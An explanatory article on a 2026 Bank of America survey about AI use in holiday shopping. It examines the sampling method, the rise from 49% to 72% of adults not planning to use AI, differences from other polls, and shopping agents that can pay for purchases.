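# The 2026 Bank of America survey on using AI for holiday shopping

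## What the survey found and what AI shopping tools do

In a September 2026 Bank of America survey, 72% of US adults said they did not plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for their holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. People who declined to use AI most often gave personal or ethical reasons. Many also felt that AI takes away the personal side of giving a gift, and a smaller group did not trust its recommendations.

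In shopping, the term "AI tools" covers two kinds of software. An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot, or a feature of a shop or search engine, that answers questions about products, compares them and suggests what to buy. A shopping agent also acts for the shopper, for example by filling a cart or paying. The difference matters when interpreting the 72% figure, because a person can be happy to ask a chatbot about headphones but refuse to let it pay for them.

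AI was a side topic in the survey. When Bank of America released the results on October 29, its headline finding was about when people planned to shop. EconoTimes' *Bank of America Poll Finds More U.S. Shoppers...* (2026) reported that 29% of respondents expected to do most of their shopping in early to mid-December, while 17% named Black Friday, the day of sales after Thanksgiving. The answers about AI appeared in the business magazine *Fortune* on November 14, where Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, compared them with a year of product launches by Google, Meta and OpenAI.

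### The sample

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online from September 10 to 12, 2026. It questioned 2,062 adults from its KnowledgePanel, a standing pool of people who answer its surveys.

The KnowledgePanel gives Ipsos a probability sample, one whose members the pollster picked at random from nearly the whole population, so that each person's chance of selection is known. The usual alternative is an opt-in sample: people sign up to take surveys, and the pollster afterwards balances the answers to match the population's age, sex, income and region. Balancing of this kind cannot correct for a trait that the pollster leaves out of it. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with new technology than others of the same age and income, which is a real worry when the question is about AI. (Both kinds of survey can take place online. What separates them is how people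 came to be on the list.)

Ipsos puts the margin of sampling error at ±2.2 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.2 points of the answer it would get by asking everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 2,062, it is 2.2 points, which matches Ipsos's figure. For an answer of 72%, it is about 1.9 points, so chance in picking respondents could plausibly have moved the result to 70% or 74%, but not close to 50%.

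A larger sample would narrow this range but wouldn't necessarily make the poll better. In early October, the National Retail Federation, the trade group for US retailers, polled 8,094 adults about their holiday plans. That was about four times as many people as in this poll, and the margin of error was half as large, at ±1.1 points. But the margin is calculated only from the sample size and the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, so it doesn't account for a misleading question or an unrepresentative sample.

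Random selection also doesn't correct for the gap between plans and behavior, and the 72% measures only what people said they would do. Ipsos finished its interviews almost eleven weeks before Black Friday and more than three months before Christmas, when many respondents had presumably bought nothing yet. As Sataua notes, Bank of America has no data on whether shoppers are actually using AI less. People also tend to follow their plans less closely when they buy gifts at the last minute.

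### Reasons and planned uses

Sataua reports three reasons, each as a share of the people who did not plan to use AI. Multiplying each share by 0.72 gives the share of all adults who cited that reason, which is more useful for most purposes.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of those who declined | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or ethical reasons | 42% | about 30% |
| AI takes away the personal aspect of gift giving | 37% | about 27% |
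| No trust in AI recommendations | 26% | about 19% |

The three shares in the middle column add up to 105%, so some people gave more than one reason. The shares in the last column therefore overlap too, and adding them would count some adults twice.

Distrust was the least cited of the three reasons, given by about one adult in five. This is perhaps surprising, since an AI shopping assistant might be wrong or might push whatever product earns somebody a commission. Considerably more adults objected that AI takes the personal aspect out of a gift. Better recommendations would not answer that objection, because a shopper who thinks that choosing the present is their own job has no use for even an excellent suggestion.

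About 1,480 respondents declined to use AI, so the margin of error on each reason is roughly 2.5 points. The 11-point gap between the loss of the personal aspect and distrust is far too wide to be due to sampling error, but the 5-point gap between the top two reasons is much less certain.

The top reason, "personal or ethical," is also the hardest to interpret because it combines two motives that may have little to do with each other. Someone who enjoys wandering around shops has a personal reason, while someone who objects to how companies build AI systems has an ethical one. The three percentages therefore don't show how many of the 30% of adults in this group have a moral objection to AI. Personal reasons could also overlap with the second answer, about gift giving, which would make the two categories less distinct than they look in a table.

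Distrust was the third most common reason adults gave for declining to use AI, at 19%. That figure leaves out people who planned to use AI but doubted its recommendations, such as a shopper who asks a chatbot for the lowest price on a toy and then checks the shop's own page. The share of adults who distrust AI recommendations is therefore probably higher than 19%.

In the survey, 17% of adults planned to use AI to compare prices or deals, 14% to look for gift ideas, and 7% to help with a card or message. Each person could pick several uses. Among the 28% of adults who remained open to using AI, about three in five planned to compare prices with it, half wanted gift ideas, and a quarter wanted help with a card or message.

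The popularity of price comparison fits the rest of the survey, in which respondents were careful with money. According to EconoTimes, 48% expected to spend about the same as in the previous season, 39% expected to spend less, and 12% planned to spend more. Ipsos also found that 63% base their holiday spending strictly on their own budgets and not on what friends or family spend. Yet most of those who planned to hold or cut their spending did not plan to compare prices with AI. They made up 87% of adults, and only 17% of all adults planned to use AI this way, so at least 70% of adults meant to hold or cut their spending without using AI to compare prices. Either something put them off AI despite the chance of a bargain, or they had other ways of finding one.

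Gift ideas are the more revealing case because the software helps choose the present itself. In the survey, 14% of adults planned to use AI for gift ideas, while about twice as many declined to use AI because they felt it takes away the personal aspect of giving. Still, 14% is not much below the 17% for prices, so many people willing to use AI at all saw no difficulty in asking it what to give.

An AI shopping assistant can do all three of these tasks without filling a cart or paying. Respondents said they distrusted recommendations, which is different from fearing that an agent might buy the wrong thing or mishandle a card. The 72% is best read as an answer about AI help in general rather than about shopping agents in particular.

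### From comparing to paying

Technology companies nonetheless put much of their effort in 2026 into shopping agents. That year's products differ mainly in how much of a purchase they handle, and therefore in what the shopper still has to approve.

Comparing products is the most limited use of AI shopping tools. A shopper tells a chatbot, most famously OpenAI's ChatGPT, what they want, perhaps a waterproof jacket under a certain price, and it lists candidates and their differences. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to research products, compare options and decide what to buy. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products by March 2026. The shopper has nothing to approve at this stage because they still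 have to go to a shop and buy the jacket themselves, often by following a link in the chatbot's answer. The software company Adobe expected visits from AI tools to US retail sites to rise by 130% over the 2026 season.

A tool that makes suggestions without a new request goes a little further. Google presented one, an AI shopping cart called Universal Cart, at its 2026 I/O conference. According to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), a shopper can add products from different retailers while using Google's search engine or its chatbot Gemini, and later while watching YouTube or reading Gmail. The cart then tracks each product's price, shows the price history and sends an alert when an item is back in stock. It can also suggest alternatives. In Google's example, a person is building a computer with parts from several shops, and the cart flags two parts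 that don't work together and suggests a replacement. Because the cart is built on Google's digital wallet, it can also factor in card perks, loyalty programs and merchants' offers.

The shopper decides whether to buy and can either check out with Google Pay or move the items to the retailer's site and finish there. In both cases the retailer remains the seller. Google planned to bring Universal Cart to US users of its search engine and Gemini over the summer, so some of the people Ipsos questioned in September may already have come across it.

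With Universal Cart, the shopper still picks the products. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers an agent called Muse that does more of this work. According to Sataua, Muse can search for products and prepare purchases for approval, so the shopper only has to review each purchase and accept or refuse it. This is a substantial change for gifts, because the software searches and narrows the options before the giver gets involved.

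A current example of a tool for the last step, payment, is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that when a dot has found something to buy, the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then pays with a token that stands in for the card number, so the agent never has access to the real card details. OpenAI requires the security check for every purchase, and card rewards and protections for eligible disputes still apply.

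ChatGPT Wallet currently handles checkout, but the user still makes the final decision to buy. OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time, although it has not removed the approval step so far.

Very few people could use the wallet in the 2026 season. OpenAI opened it first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid plans, who are at least 18 and have a US card from one of the three networks. Inquisitr reports that nearly 100 million people, or about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for any version of it. A retailer's website that blocks automated visitors will also block a shopping agent unless the retailer makes an exception, and a fraud filter may reject an agent's legitimate order. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers have banned agents from their platforms outright. OpenAI launched an earlier feature for buying inside ChatGPT,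 Instant Checkout, in the fall of 2025 and soon moved away from it.

Ipsos finished its interviews two months before the wallet launched, so respondents could not have been accepting or rejecting it. If respondents in September had a specific tool in mind, it would have been an earlier one. *Fortune* published the survey's AI results the day after the launch, so readers could easily mistake the 72% for a response to agents that pay.

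Google has prepared for purchases that the shopper does not approve one by one. Its Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for payments by agents, lets a shopper name the brands and products they want and set a spending limit. The agent buys only when an offer meets those conditions. If the shopper wants to return something, the shopper, the merchant and the payment processor can all consult the same tamper-proof digital record of the shopper's instructions. In April 2026 Google added a mode called "Human Not Present". The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys limited-release tickets the moment they go on sale. The shopper approves the conditions in advance, and nobody checks whether the particular item is the right one before the payment is made.

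## Did reluctance rise from 49% to 72% in a year?

Bank of America also asked about AI in its 2025 holiday survey, and the answers were much more favorable. Meadowlands Media's *Bank of America Holiday Spending Survey Shows Discounts Top Shopping Lists* reported that half of consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping, including 71% of Gen Z (people born after 1995). Respondents planned to use AI to compare prices or deals (28%), get gift ideas (23%), track their spending or stay on budget (19%), and write gift messages or cards (16%).

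The table compares the two years. Its last column gives the change as a share of the 2025 figure.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan to use AI | 49% | 72% | +23 | +47% |
| Compare prices or deals | 28% | 17% | −11 | −39% |
| Get gift ideas | 23% | 14% | −9 | −39% |
| Write messages or cards | 16% | 7% | −9 | −56% |

The share of adults who planned to use AI fell from 51% to 28%, a relative drop of 45%. The shares planning to use it for price comparison and for gift ideas each fell by about 39%. The share planning to use it for writing messages fell by about 56%, though because the figures are rounded to whole percentages, the true fall could be anywhere from 52% to 61%.

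The people who still planned to use AI wanted it for much the same things as before. Among those planning to use it, the share who intended to compare prices rose from about 55% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The share who intended to look for gift ideas rose from 45% to 50%, and the share who intended to write messages fell from 31% to 25%. Most of the change therefore comes from people who no longer planned to use AI.

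### Chance and wording

A rise of 23 points is far too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between two separate polls is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p* is the share who gave the answer in each year and *n* is the number of people asked. With 49% of 2,010 people in 2025 and 72% of 2,062 people in 2026, the margin is 2.9 points, and the rise is almost eight times that. The falls in the three tasks are also several times larger than their margins, which run from about 2 to 2.5 points.

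The formula applies strictly only to random samples, and the 2025 respondents may not have been picked at random. It is still a fair guide to how much results can vary by chance in samples of this size. So either people's plans changed or something about the surveys did.

Sataua reports that the bank says it asked the AI question the same way in both years, which would rule out the simplest explanation for the higher figure, a change of wording. Both surveys also took place between late August and mid-September.

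Part of the rise, however, may be a reaction to newer products that do more, rather than a change in opinion about chatbots that compare products. When the bank asked about AI tools in the summer of 2025, OpenAI had not yet launched its first feature for buying inside ChatGPT, and Google had not presented its Universal Cart. By September 2026, some respondents may have taken "AI tools" to mean software that fills a cart and asks for a payment card. This is probably not the main explanation, because comparing prices meant much the same thing in both years, and support for using AI to do it still fell by more than a third.

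### How the bank found its 2025 respondents

The bigger doubt is about who answered. In 2026 Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, a probability sample. The bank published much less about its 2025 survey. Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2025), a regular economic bulletin from the bank's think tank, ends with a short note on it. The survey ran online from August 21 to September 1, 2025, with 2,010 adults whose makeup matched the US Census on age, gender, household income and region. (The institute calls it the "2024 Holiday Survey," which must be a slip, given the dates.) The institute doesn't name the polling company or the panel, or give a margin of error.

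Matching on those four traits is typical of an opt-in sample. Bank of America Institute's *2025 Consumer Spending and Saving Behaviors* (2025), the bank's survey on summer travel and entertainment that year, seems to have used the same method. Its method note is worded almost identically, for a sample of 2,004 adults, and also doesn't name a pollster or panel.

Bank of America's *Confronted With Higher Living Costs* (2025), a release about young adults' finances, named Ipsos as the pollster, explained that the sample combined opt-in sources with the probability-based KnowledgePanel, and gave a margin of error of ±3.1 points for the 1,069 adults in the general sample. Because the bank published these details for that survey, their absence from the holiday survey hints that it didn't use a probability panel.

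This is only a hint that the bank switched from one kind of sample to the other between the two holiday surveys, and nothing in its brief note confirms it. The bank may have used a probability panel in 2025 and not mentioned it, or it may have blended the two kinds of sample, as it did for the study of young adults. But the possibility is serious enough to ask how much of the rise such a switch could produce.

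### What a different sample can do to the answers

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) is a large American test of this question. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of about 5,000 adults each, three from probability panels and three from opt-in suppliers. It weighted all six the same way and compared the answers with high-quality official figures on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. The opt-in samples differed from the official figures by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels.

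The size of the error depended heavily on the subject. According to Pew Research Center, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had never tried vaping by 12 points. They were close to the truth on citizenship and the 2020 presidential vote. They did better than the probability panels on voter turnout, which the panels overstated by 8 or 9 points because they attract people interested in civic life. Pew warns that different subjects or weights might have changed the ranking.

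Pew Research Center also found that opt-in samples were less accurate for younger adults. They were off by an average of 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over, 7.5 points for those aged 30 to 64 and 11.2 points for those aged 18 to 29. Probability panels were off by an average of 3.6 points for the youngest group. Adults born after 1995 were at most 29 when the bank ran its 2025 survey, so the bank's Gen Z group is almost exactly the age group for which opt-in samples do worst. If the bank did use such a sample, the 71% for Gen Z is the least reliable of the 2025 results.

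Much of the error seems to come from what Pew calls "bogus respondents," people who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, about 8% of all respondents and 15% of those who said they were under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. On the probability panels, about 1% of each group did. Opt-in surveys often pay a small reward, and some respondents may suspect that a "no" will end the interview before they earn it.

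Weighting does little to fix this, because someone who makes up answers may also make up an age. If they claim to be 22, the pollster counts them as a 22-year-old, and may give their answers extra weight if the sample has too few young people.

Polls can also get different results from identically worded questions, as Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* shows. In January 2024, Pew asked its own probability panel five questions taken word for word from an opt-in poll conducted the month before. In the opt-in poll, 48% of adults under 30 said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. This 25-point gap is about as large as the rise in the Bank of America survey, although it concerns only young adults, the group for which opt-in polls are least accurate.

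None of this research concerned AI, but there is also some evidence that people who volunteer for surveys are unusually keen on new things. In *Calibrating Non-Probability Internet Samples with Probability Samples Using Early Adopter Characteristics*, DiSogra, Cobb and colleagues (2011) compared opt-in respondents with members of a probability panel on questions such as whether they usually try new products before others do. The opt-in respondents scored significantly higher.

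The closest thing to a direct test on AI is *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) from GESIS, a German social science institute. It compares two groups who answered the same questions about ChatGPT in 2023. GESIS recruited 1,768 people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and 800 from an existing survey with a random sample. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the group recruited through advertisements. Across all the answers about use, from regular use to never having heard of ChatGPT, the two groups differed by an average of 37% in relative terms. On attitudes to AI, the average difference was only 15%. For a question about planned use, the difference would presumably fall between those two figures.

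Results can also differ between opt-in panels. EMI, which supplies survey samples, found that 49% of people on one panel used generative AI for help with writing, more than 10 points higher than on any other panel it compared. The share who used AI to make images differed by 17 points between the highest and lowest panels. So even if the bank used opt-in respondents in both years, changing suppliers could have shifted an AI result by more than chance would.

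### How much of the rise could this explain?

By a rough calculation, yes-sayers could account for only about 4 points of the 23-point change. Suppose that 8% of the bank's 2025 respondents ticked every use of AI on offer, in line with the share of habitual yes-sayers in Pew's opt-in samples. If *t* is the share of sincere respondents who planned to use AI, the survey result would be 0.08 + 0.92*t*. That equals 51% when *t* is about 47%, so the yes-sayers would have added about 4 points to planned AI use.

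People who tick every box would have distorted the individual tasks much more. The same correction lowers the 2025 figures from 28% to about 22% for price comparison, from 23% to 16% for gift ideas, and from 16% to 9% for message writing. The falls to 17%, 14% and 7% in 2026 then look modest. The particularly steep fall in message writing would be mostly an illusion, because these respondents inflate a rare answer proportionally more than a common one. So the evidence that shoppers turned against AI for this task, the most personal of the three, is weaker than it looks in the table.

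To account for the whole rise, yes-sayers would need to have been about 32% of the 2025 sample. This is far above Pew's 8%, but Pew collected its data in 2021, before chatbots could fill in questionnaires convincingly. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, say that fraud rates of 15 to 30% are now common in nonprobability surveys. Both work for NORC, a research organization that sells access to its own probability panel, so they have a conflict of interest. Survey companies also presumably remove many false respondents before publishing, and not all of those who remain would claim to use AI. If false respondents made up 15% of the sample and all claimed to use AI, they would account for about 9 points of the 23-point rise.

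An excess of real technology enthusiasts would add to that. If an opt-in sample doubled the share of people who planned to use AI, as the German advertisements did for regular ChatGPT use, a true figure of 28% would appear as 56%, which would be enough to account for the entire rise in reluctance. This is an extreme case, because regular ChatGPT users were a small group in 2023 and a small share is easier to double than a large one. People who click on a Facebook advertisement are also probably further from the average than members of a commercial panel that a pollster has balanced by age and income.

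The largest errors Pew lists for all adults, averaged over its three opt-in samples, were about 15 or 16 points. A change of sample would therefore probably explain some of the 23-point rise, and perhaps much of it, but not all of it. The 49% from 2025 is the more doubtful figure, because Ipsos's design gives the 72% a much firmer basis.

Verasight, a survey company, would dispute that ranking. It argues that a probability sample is no longer a useful sign of accurate data, because social changes have made random sampling much harder to do properly. The concern has some basis, since a pollster can pick addresses at random, but many of the people who live there will decline to join a panel, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If people who are wary of AI were unusually willing to join the KnowledgePanel, the 72% would be too high. There is no particular evidence that they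 are, whereas the research on early adopters and the German comparison both suggest that opt-in samples lean toward technology.

### Did other answers jump too?

If the bank changed the kind of sample it used, answers unrelated to AI might also have changed sharply, and two did. The share of respondents who named Black Friday as their main shopping time fell from 25% in 2025 to 17% in 2026, while the share who expected to do most of their shopping in early to mid-December rose from 19% to 29%. The margin of error on each change is about 2.5 points, so neither is plausibly due to chance.

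Spending plans did not detectably change. The share of respondents who planned to spend at least as much as the year before was 58% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error of about 3 points.

The shift in timing is hard to reconcile with a National Retail Federation poll reported by EconoTimes. In that poll, 64% of consumers said they were likely to make most of their holiday purchases over Thanksgiving weekend, compared with 63% in 2025. Black Friday falls on that weekend, so a large move away from it should show up in the federation's figure. The questions in the two polls covered different periods, as EconoTimes points out, so the results are not directly comparable. Shoppers could have moved from Friday to the following Monday without affecting the federation's result. But that Monday was November 30 in 2026, so such a move would not explain why so many more of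 the bank's respondents chose December.

These jumps make it somewhat more likely that the sample changed. People who answer surveys for rewards may also be keener than average on a day of discounts. The steady answer on spending doesn't rule out a change in the sample, because Pew's opt-in samples were accurate on some subjects and badly wrong on others. But real changes in shopping habits could have produced the same pattern, and two jumps and one steady answer are weak evidence.

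### The bank's own explanation

Lora Monfared, who heads consumer credit card products at Bank of America, treats the rise as a change in shoppers. She told *Fortune* that people might be choosing more carefully which tasks to give AI, partly because they are watching what they spend. She also suggested that the curiosity of 2025 had partly worn off, leaving "a bit of AI fatigue."

The figures fit reasonably well with the explanation that curiosity about AI wore off. People who planned to try AI in 2025 mainly because it was new would have had no strong attachment to any one task, so when they lost interest, support for different tasks should have fallen by similar proportions. Support for price comparison and gift ideas both fell by 39%.

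Greater selectivity explains the change less well. If shoppers had kept AI for the jobs it does best, its more practical uses should have stayed about as common. Among those who still planned to use AI, the share who wanted to compare prices did rise from 55% to 61%, but this is only just outside the margin of error. Tighter budgets are an even weaker explanation. Shoppers who are short of money have a good reason to compare prices, yet the share of all adults who planned to do so with AI fell by 11 points.

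Monfared's account also involves a change within individuals, which two separate polls can't show. The bank would have to question the same people twice to find out whether they tried AI in 2025 and then gave up on it. It also can't check the explanation against behavior, because it has no data on actual use.

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. This is consistent with the bank's result, because a person may like using a chatbot at work and still not want its help with presents. But any fatigue with AI had not kept new people from trying it.

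## Why other polls found more AI use

The Bank of America survey found that 28% of adults planned to use AI for holiday shopping, the lowest of nine US figures published for the 2026 season. The others range from 34% to 82%. Much of that spread comes from pollsters asking different questions of different groups of people, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

The next lowest figure is from the survey company YouGov, reported in 94.5 WPTI's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication for online retailers, worked with the research firm Bizrate Insights to survey shoppers. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) gives the National Retail Federation's own figure.

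The highest figures come from companies with something to sell to retailers or shoppers. Narvar, which published *Sixty-Five Percent of Consumers Will Use AI to Shop This Holiday Season* (2026), makes AI tools that help shops handle deliveries and returns. Attentive and Optimove, which also ran polls, are marketing companies. Retail Dive's *As the holidays near, two-thirds of shoppers are using AI* (2026) covered Attentive's poll, and the digital advertising news site PPC Land (2026) covered Optimove's. Zeta Global, which described its sample in *2026 Holiday Marketing Insights* (2026), sells marketing technology. Visa, which supplied Lawrence's article *82% of Gen Z is open to using AI for holiday shopping* (2026), is one of OpenAI's partners in ChatGPT Wallet.

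The fourth column of the table follows each pollster's or reporter's description of the question.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | September 10–12 | 2,062 adults | Plans to use AI tools for holiday shopping | 28% |
| YouGov | Reported October 9 | Likely holiday shoppers | Plans to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday | 34% |
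| Digital Commerce 360 and Bizrate | July | 1,018 online shoppers | Use of AI for shopping in the past six months | 40% |
| National Retail Federation | November | Holiday shoppers | Plans to use AI to support holiday shopping | 49% |
| Narvar | Published August 24 | 1,348 people planning to shop online for the holidays | Plans to use AI for at least one part of holiday shopping | 65% |
| Attentive | Reported August 4 | 600 consumers | Use of AI tools to manage purchases in the past three months | 67% |
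| Optimove | Spring | 648 adults with household incomes of $75,000 or more | Regular or occasional use of AI tools for shopping and gift ideas | 72% |
| Zeta Global | Published July | 7,600 consumers | Plans to use AI this season | Over 80% |
| Visa | Published November 23 | Gen Z | Openness to using AI for holiday shopping | 82% |

### Who answered

Bank of America's figure covers all US adults, including people who buy no gifts or never shop online. A pollster who leaves those people out will find a higher share planning to use AI. For example, if 28% of all adults plan to use AI, and all of them belong to the four-fifths of adults a pollster questions, the pollster will find 28% ÷ 0.8, or 35%.

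That is almost exactly YouGov's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. In YouGov's report from the previous year, *Cart of the deal* (2025), 46% of adults said they were likely to buy something in the Black Friday or Cyber Monday sales. If the 34% is a share of a group that size, it equals about 16% of all adults, well below the bank's 28%. Both results could still be right, since people may also use AI for presents they buy outside the sales.

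The difference in who was surveyed explains much less of the gap between the bank's 28% and the National Retail Federation's 49%. The bank's 28% of adults would equal 49% of holiday shoppers only if 57% of adults shopped for the holidays, and the real share is almost certainly much higher. If nine in ten adults shop for the holidays, 49% of shoppers is about 44% of adults, which is still 16 points above the bank's figure. The federation's result is the hardest to reconcile with the bank's because this gap remains even though both surveys covered plans for the whole season. Timing may account for some of it. Ipsos asked in mid-September, whereas by November many people had started shopping and could report what they were already doing.

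Respondents' ages also affect the result. Zeller reports that 68% of Gen Z holiday shoppers planned to use AI, compared with 63% of millennials, 47% of Generation X and 23% of baby boomers. Slightly too many young people in a sample would not change the result much. If Gen Z shoppers replaced boomers making up a tenth of the sample, the result would rise by about 4.5 points. Surveying only Gen Z, as in Visa's figure, has a far larger effect.

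Optimove restricted its sample by income instead, to households earning at least $75,000 a year. Better-off people probably use chatbots more than average, so this may have raised the 72%, but PPC Land gives no breakdown to show by how much.

### Plans, past use and openness

A poll about past use can count people who would never use AI to choose a present. Someone who asked ChatGPT about vacuum cleaners in June counts toward the 40% that Digital Commerce 360 found, even if they intend to choose every gift themselves. Such a poll may also miss people who plan to try AI for the first time in December.

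Being open to using AI is a much looser standard than either. In the same July poll, another 18.7% of online shoppers had not used AI for shopping in the past six months but were interested or curious, while 35.8% had no interest. A headline writer could correctly report that 40% of these shoppers had used AI for shopping, or that 59% had used it or were interested.

Optimove's figure for its 648 respondents varies even more depending on which answers are counted. According to PPC Land, 49% consulted AI tools regularly and 23% did so occasionally, which together make the published 72%. Including the 12% who did not use such tools but were open to them would raise the figure to 84%. People also agree more readily when a question mentions a benefit. In Narvar's poll, 65% planned to use AI, but 78% said they would use it if it made shopping feel more personalized.

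Some of the figures for past use look too high to describe US adults in general. Guskin and Schreier reported that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot by 2026, but 67% of Attentive's respondents had used tools like Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT to manage purchases within the previous three months. Optimove's figure for past use was 72%.

Attentive's result also looks high next to McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist*, which found that 68% of US consumers surveyed had used at least one AI tool for any purpose in the previous three months. The most common purpose was researching general topics, which 38% of those users mentioned, or about 26% of all consumers, so no single shopping task can have been more common than that. Yet Retail Dive reports that 58% of shoppers in Attentive's survey asked AI about a particular product. AI use may have grown between the two surveys, and the categories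 differ, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that Attentive's 600 respondents were unusually heavy users.

### How the same public could give both 28% and 65%

The bank's and Narvar's results are useful to compare because both asked about plans for the 2026 holidays. The bank asked about using AI tools for holiday shopping, and Narvar asked about using AI for "at least one part" of it. The table uses an imaginary group of 100 adults, 80 of whom plan to shop online, to show how to get from one result to the other.

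| Step | People who count as planning to use AI | People in the poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask all adults whether they plan to use AI tools | 28 | 100 | 28% |
| Keep only those who plan to shop online | 28 | 80 | 35% |
| Add online shoppers who are merely curious about AI | 43 | 80 | 54% |
| Add people who would use AI only for a side task | 52 | 80 | 65% |

The second step assumes that everyone who plans to use AI also shops online. The third applies the share of curious non-users in the Digital Commerce 360 poll, 18.7%, to the 80, which adds 15 people. They have no firm plan to use AI, but may well say yes when a pollster asks about using it for "at least one part" of their shopping.

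The nine people in the last step want AI for something they wouldn't normally call shopping. Narvar's list of uses includes such tasks. Of its respondents, 29% planned to use AI for budgeting and 15% for tasks after checkout, such as tracking packages and getting reminders about returns.

The 80 online shoppers and the last nine people are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic could work. Some of the curious people may also be among the original 28. But nobody in this example changes their mind or answers dishonestly. To produce the higher result, only 24 of the 72 people who said no to the bank, or a third, have to say yes to a broader question.

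The gap probably had other causes too, because the two polls' results also differ on tasks with nearly identical descriptions. Narvar found that 43% planned to use AI for "gift discovery," while 14% of the bank's respondents planned to use it for gift ideas. Even if all of those 14% were among the 80% who shop online, they would be only 17.5% of online shoppers.

The polls also differed on a question unrelated to AI. In Narvar's poll, 63% of shoppers expected to spend more than in 2025, compared with 12% in the bank's survey. Leaving out people who don't shop online could raise the 12% to 15% at most in the example above, so the two companies seem to have questioned different kinds of people or asked about spending very differently. Of Optimove's better-off respondents, 55% also expected to spend more. Shoppers who expect to spend more may be more willing to try a new tool, and some respondents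 may agree with whatever a survey question suggests.

In its note on method, Narvar gives the respondents' ages and says that they planned to shop online, but doesn't say how it found them. If it used an opt-in sample, made up of people who had registered to take surveys, that alone would not explain a figure as high as 65%, because YouGov also uses such a sample and its result was 34%.

### What the sponsors sell

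All five results of 65% or more come from companies that sell marketing services, retail technology or payments. The four lower results come from a bank, a survey company, a trade publication and a trade group. Nine polls that differ in so many other ways are too few to show how much a sponsor's interests raise the result.

A sponsor doesn't have to falsify anything to get a high number. It can choose whom to question, what counts as use and which result to put in the headline. Narvar set its 65% beside another finding, that only 8% of retailers felt very confident about using AI to improve the shopping experience. The contrast is helpful to a company that sells AI to retailers. (Its retail survey had 100 respondents, so the 8% represents eight people.)

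PPC Land gives an example of how much the choice of group can matter. In October 2025, Zeta Global reported that 83% of *frequent AI users* planned to rely on AI for holiday shopping decisions. People who already use AI often are the most likely to use it for presents, so the figure is a poor guide to what everyone else planned. Zeta's 2026 figure of more than 80% is for shoppers, and a reader who missed the change of group would conclude that planned use had stayed level.

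These companies' high figures also have an innocent explanation. Their customers are mostly shops that sell online, so they have good reason to survey online shoppers. But a news story misleads readers when it describes "shoppers who plan to buy online" as "Americans."

### AI that shoppers don't notice

Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "AI tools". A person can say they don't plan to use AI and then read an AI-written summary at the top of a product search. The same problem arises with assistants built into shops' own websites. According to PPC Land, Amazon said more than 300 million customers used its assistant, Rufus, during 2025. Some of them may well have thought of it as part of the shop rather than as AI.

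Even if the bank's respondents thought only of chatbots, that probably doesn't explain most of the gap between its figure and the others. Attentive and Optimove gave chatbots such as ChatGPT as their examples, which should have led people to leave out search summaries and built-in assistants, but both companies still got much higher figures than the bank.

Optimove came closest to measuring AI use that people overlook. It asked which AI shopping features respondents had used, and 55% named product recommendations, 41% chatbots, 31% visual search, 26% personalized deals and 23% advice on size or fit. As PPC Land points out, retail sites have had recommendation engines for well over a decade, often without shoppers knowing it. The 55% therefore includes only those who recognized the feature.

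In the same survey, 81% of respondents named Amazon as a preferred retailer, and 45% did not report using recommendations. These groups must overlap by at least 26% of respondents (81 + 45 − 100), so at least a quarter of the sample favored a shop full of product recommendations but did not report using any. Some of these people may have seen the recommendations and ignored every one.

The answers about chatbots are also odd. While 72% of respondents said they had consulted tools such as ChatGPT for shopping ideas, only 41% said they had used chatbots as a shopping feature. Some people who had just reported using AI did not do so again when the question mentioned chatbots, perhaps because many took "chatbot" to mean the help window on a shop's website.

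MediaPost's *Data Shows AI Influencing Holiday Shopping As Consumers Spend Less* reported that 68% of respondents to Deloitte's 2025 holiday survey expected to use tools for comparing prices and products, about twice the share who planned to use generative AI (AI that creates text or images). Search engines and shops have been adding generative AI to comparison tools, so some of these shoppers, too, may have used it without intending to.

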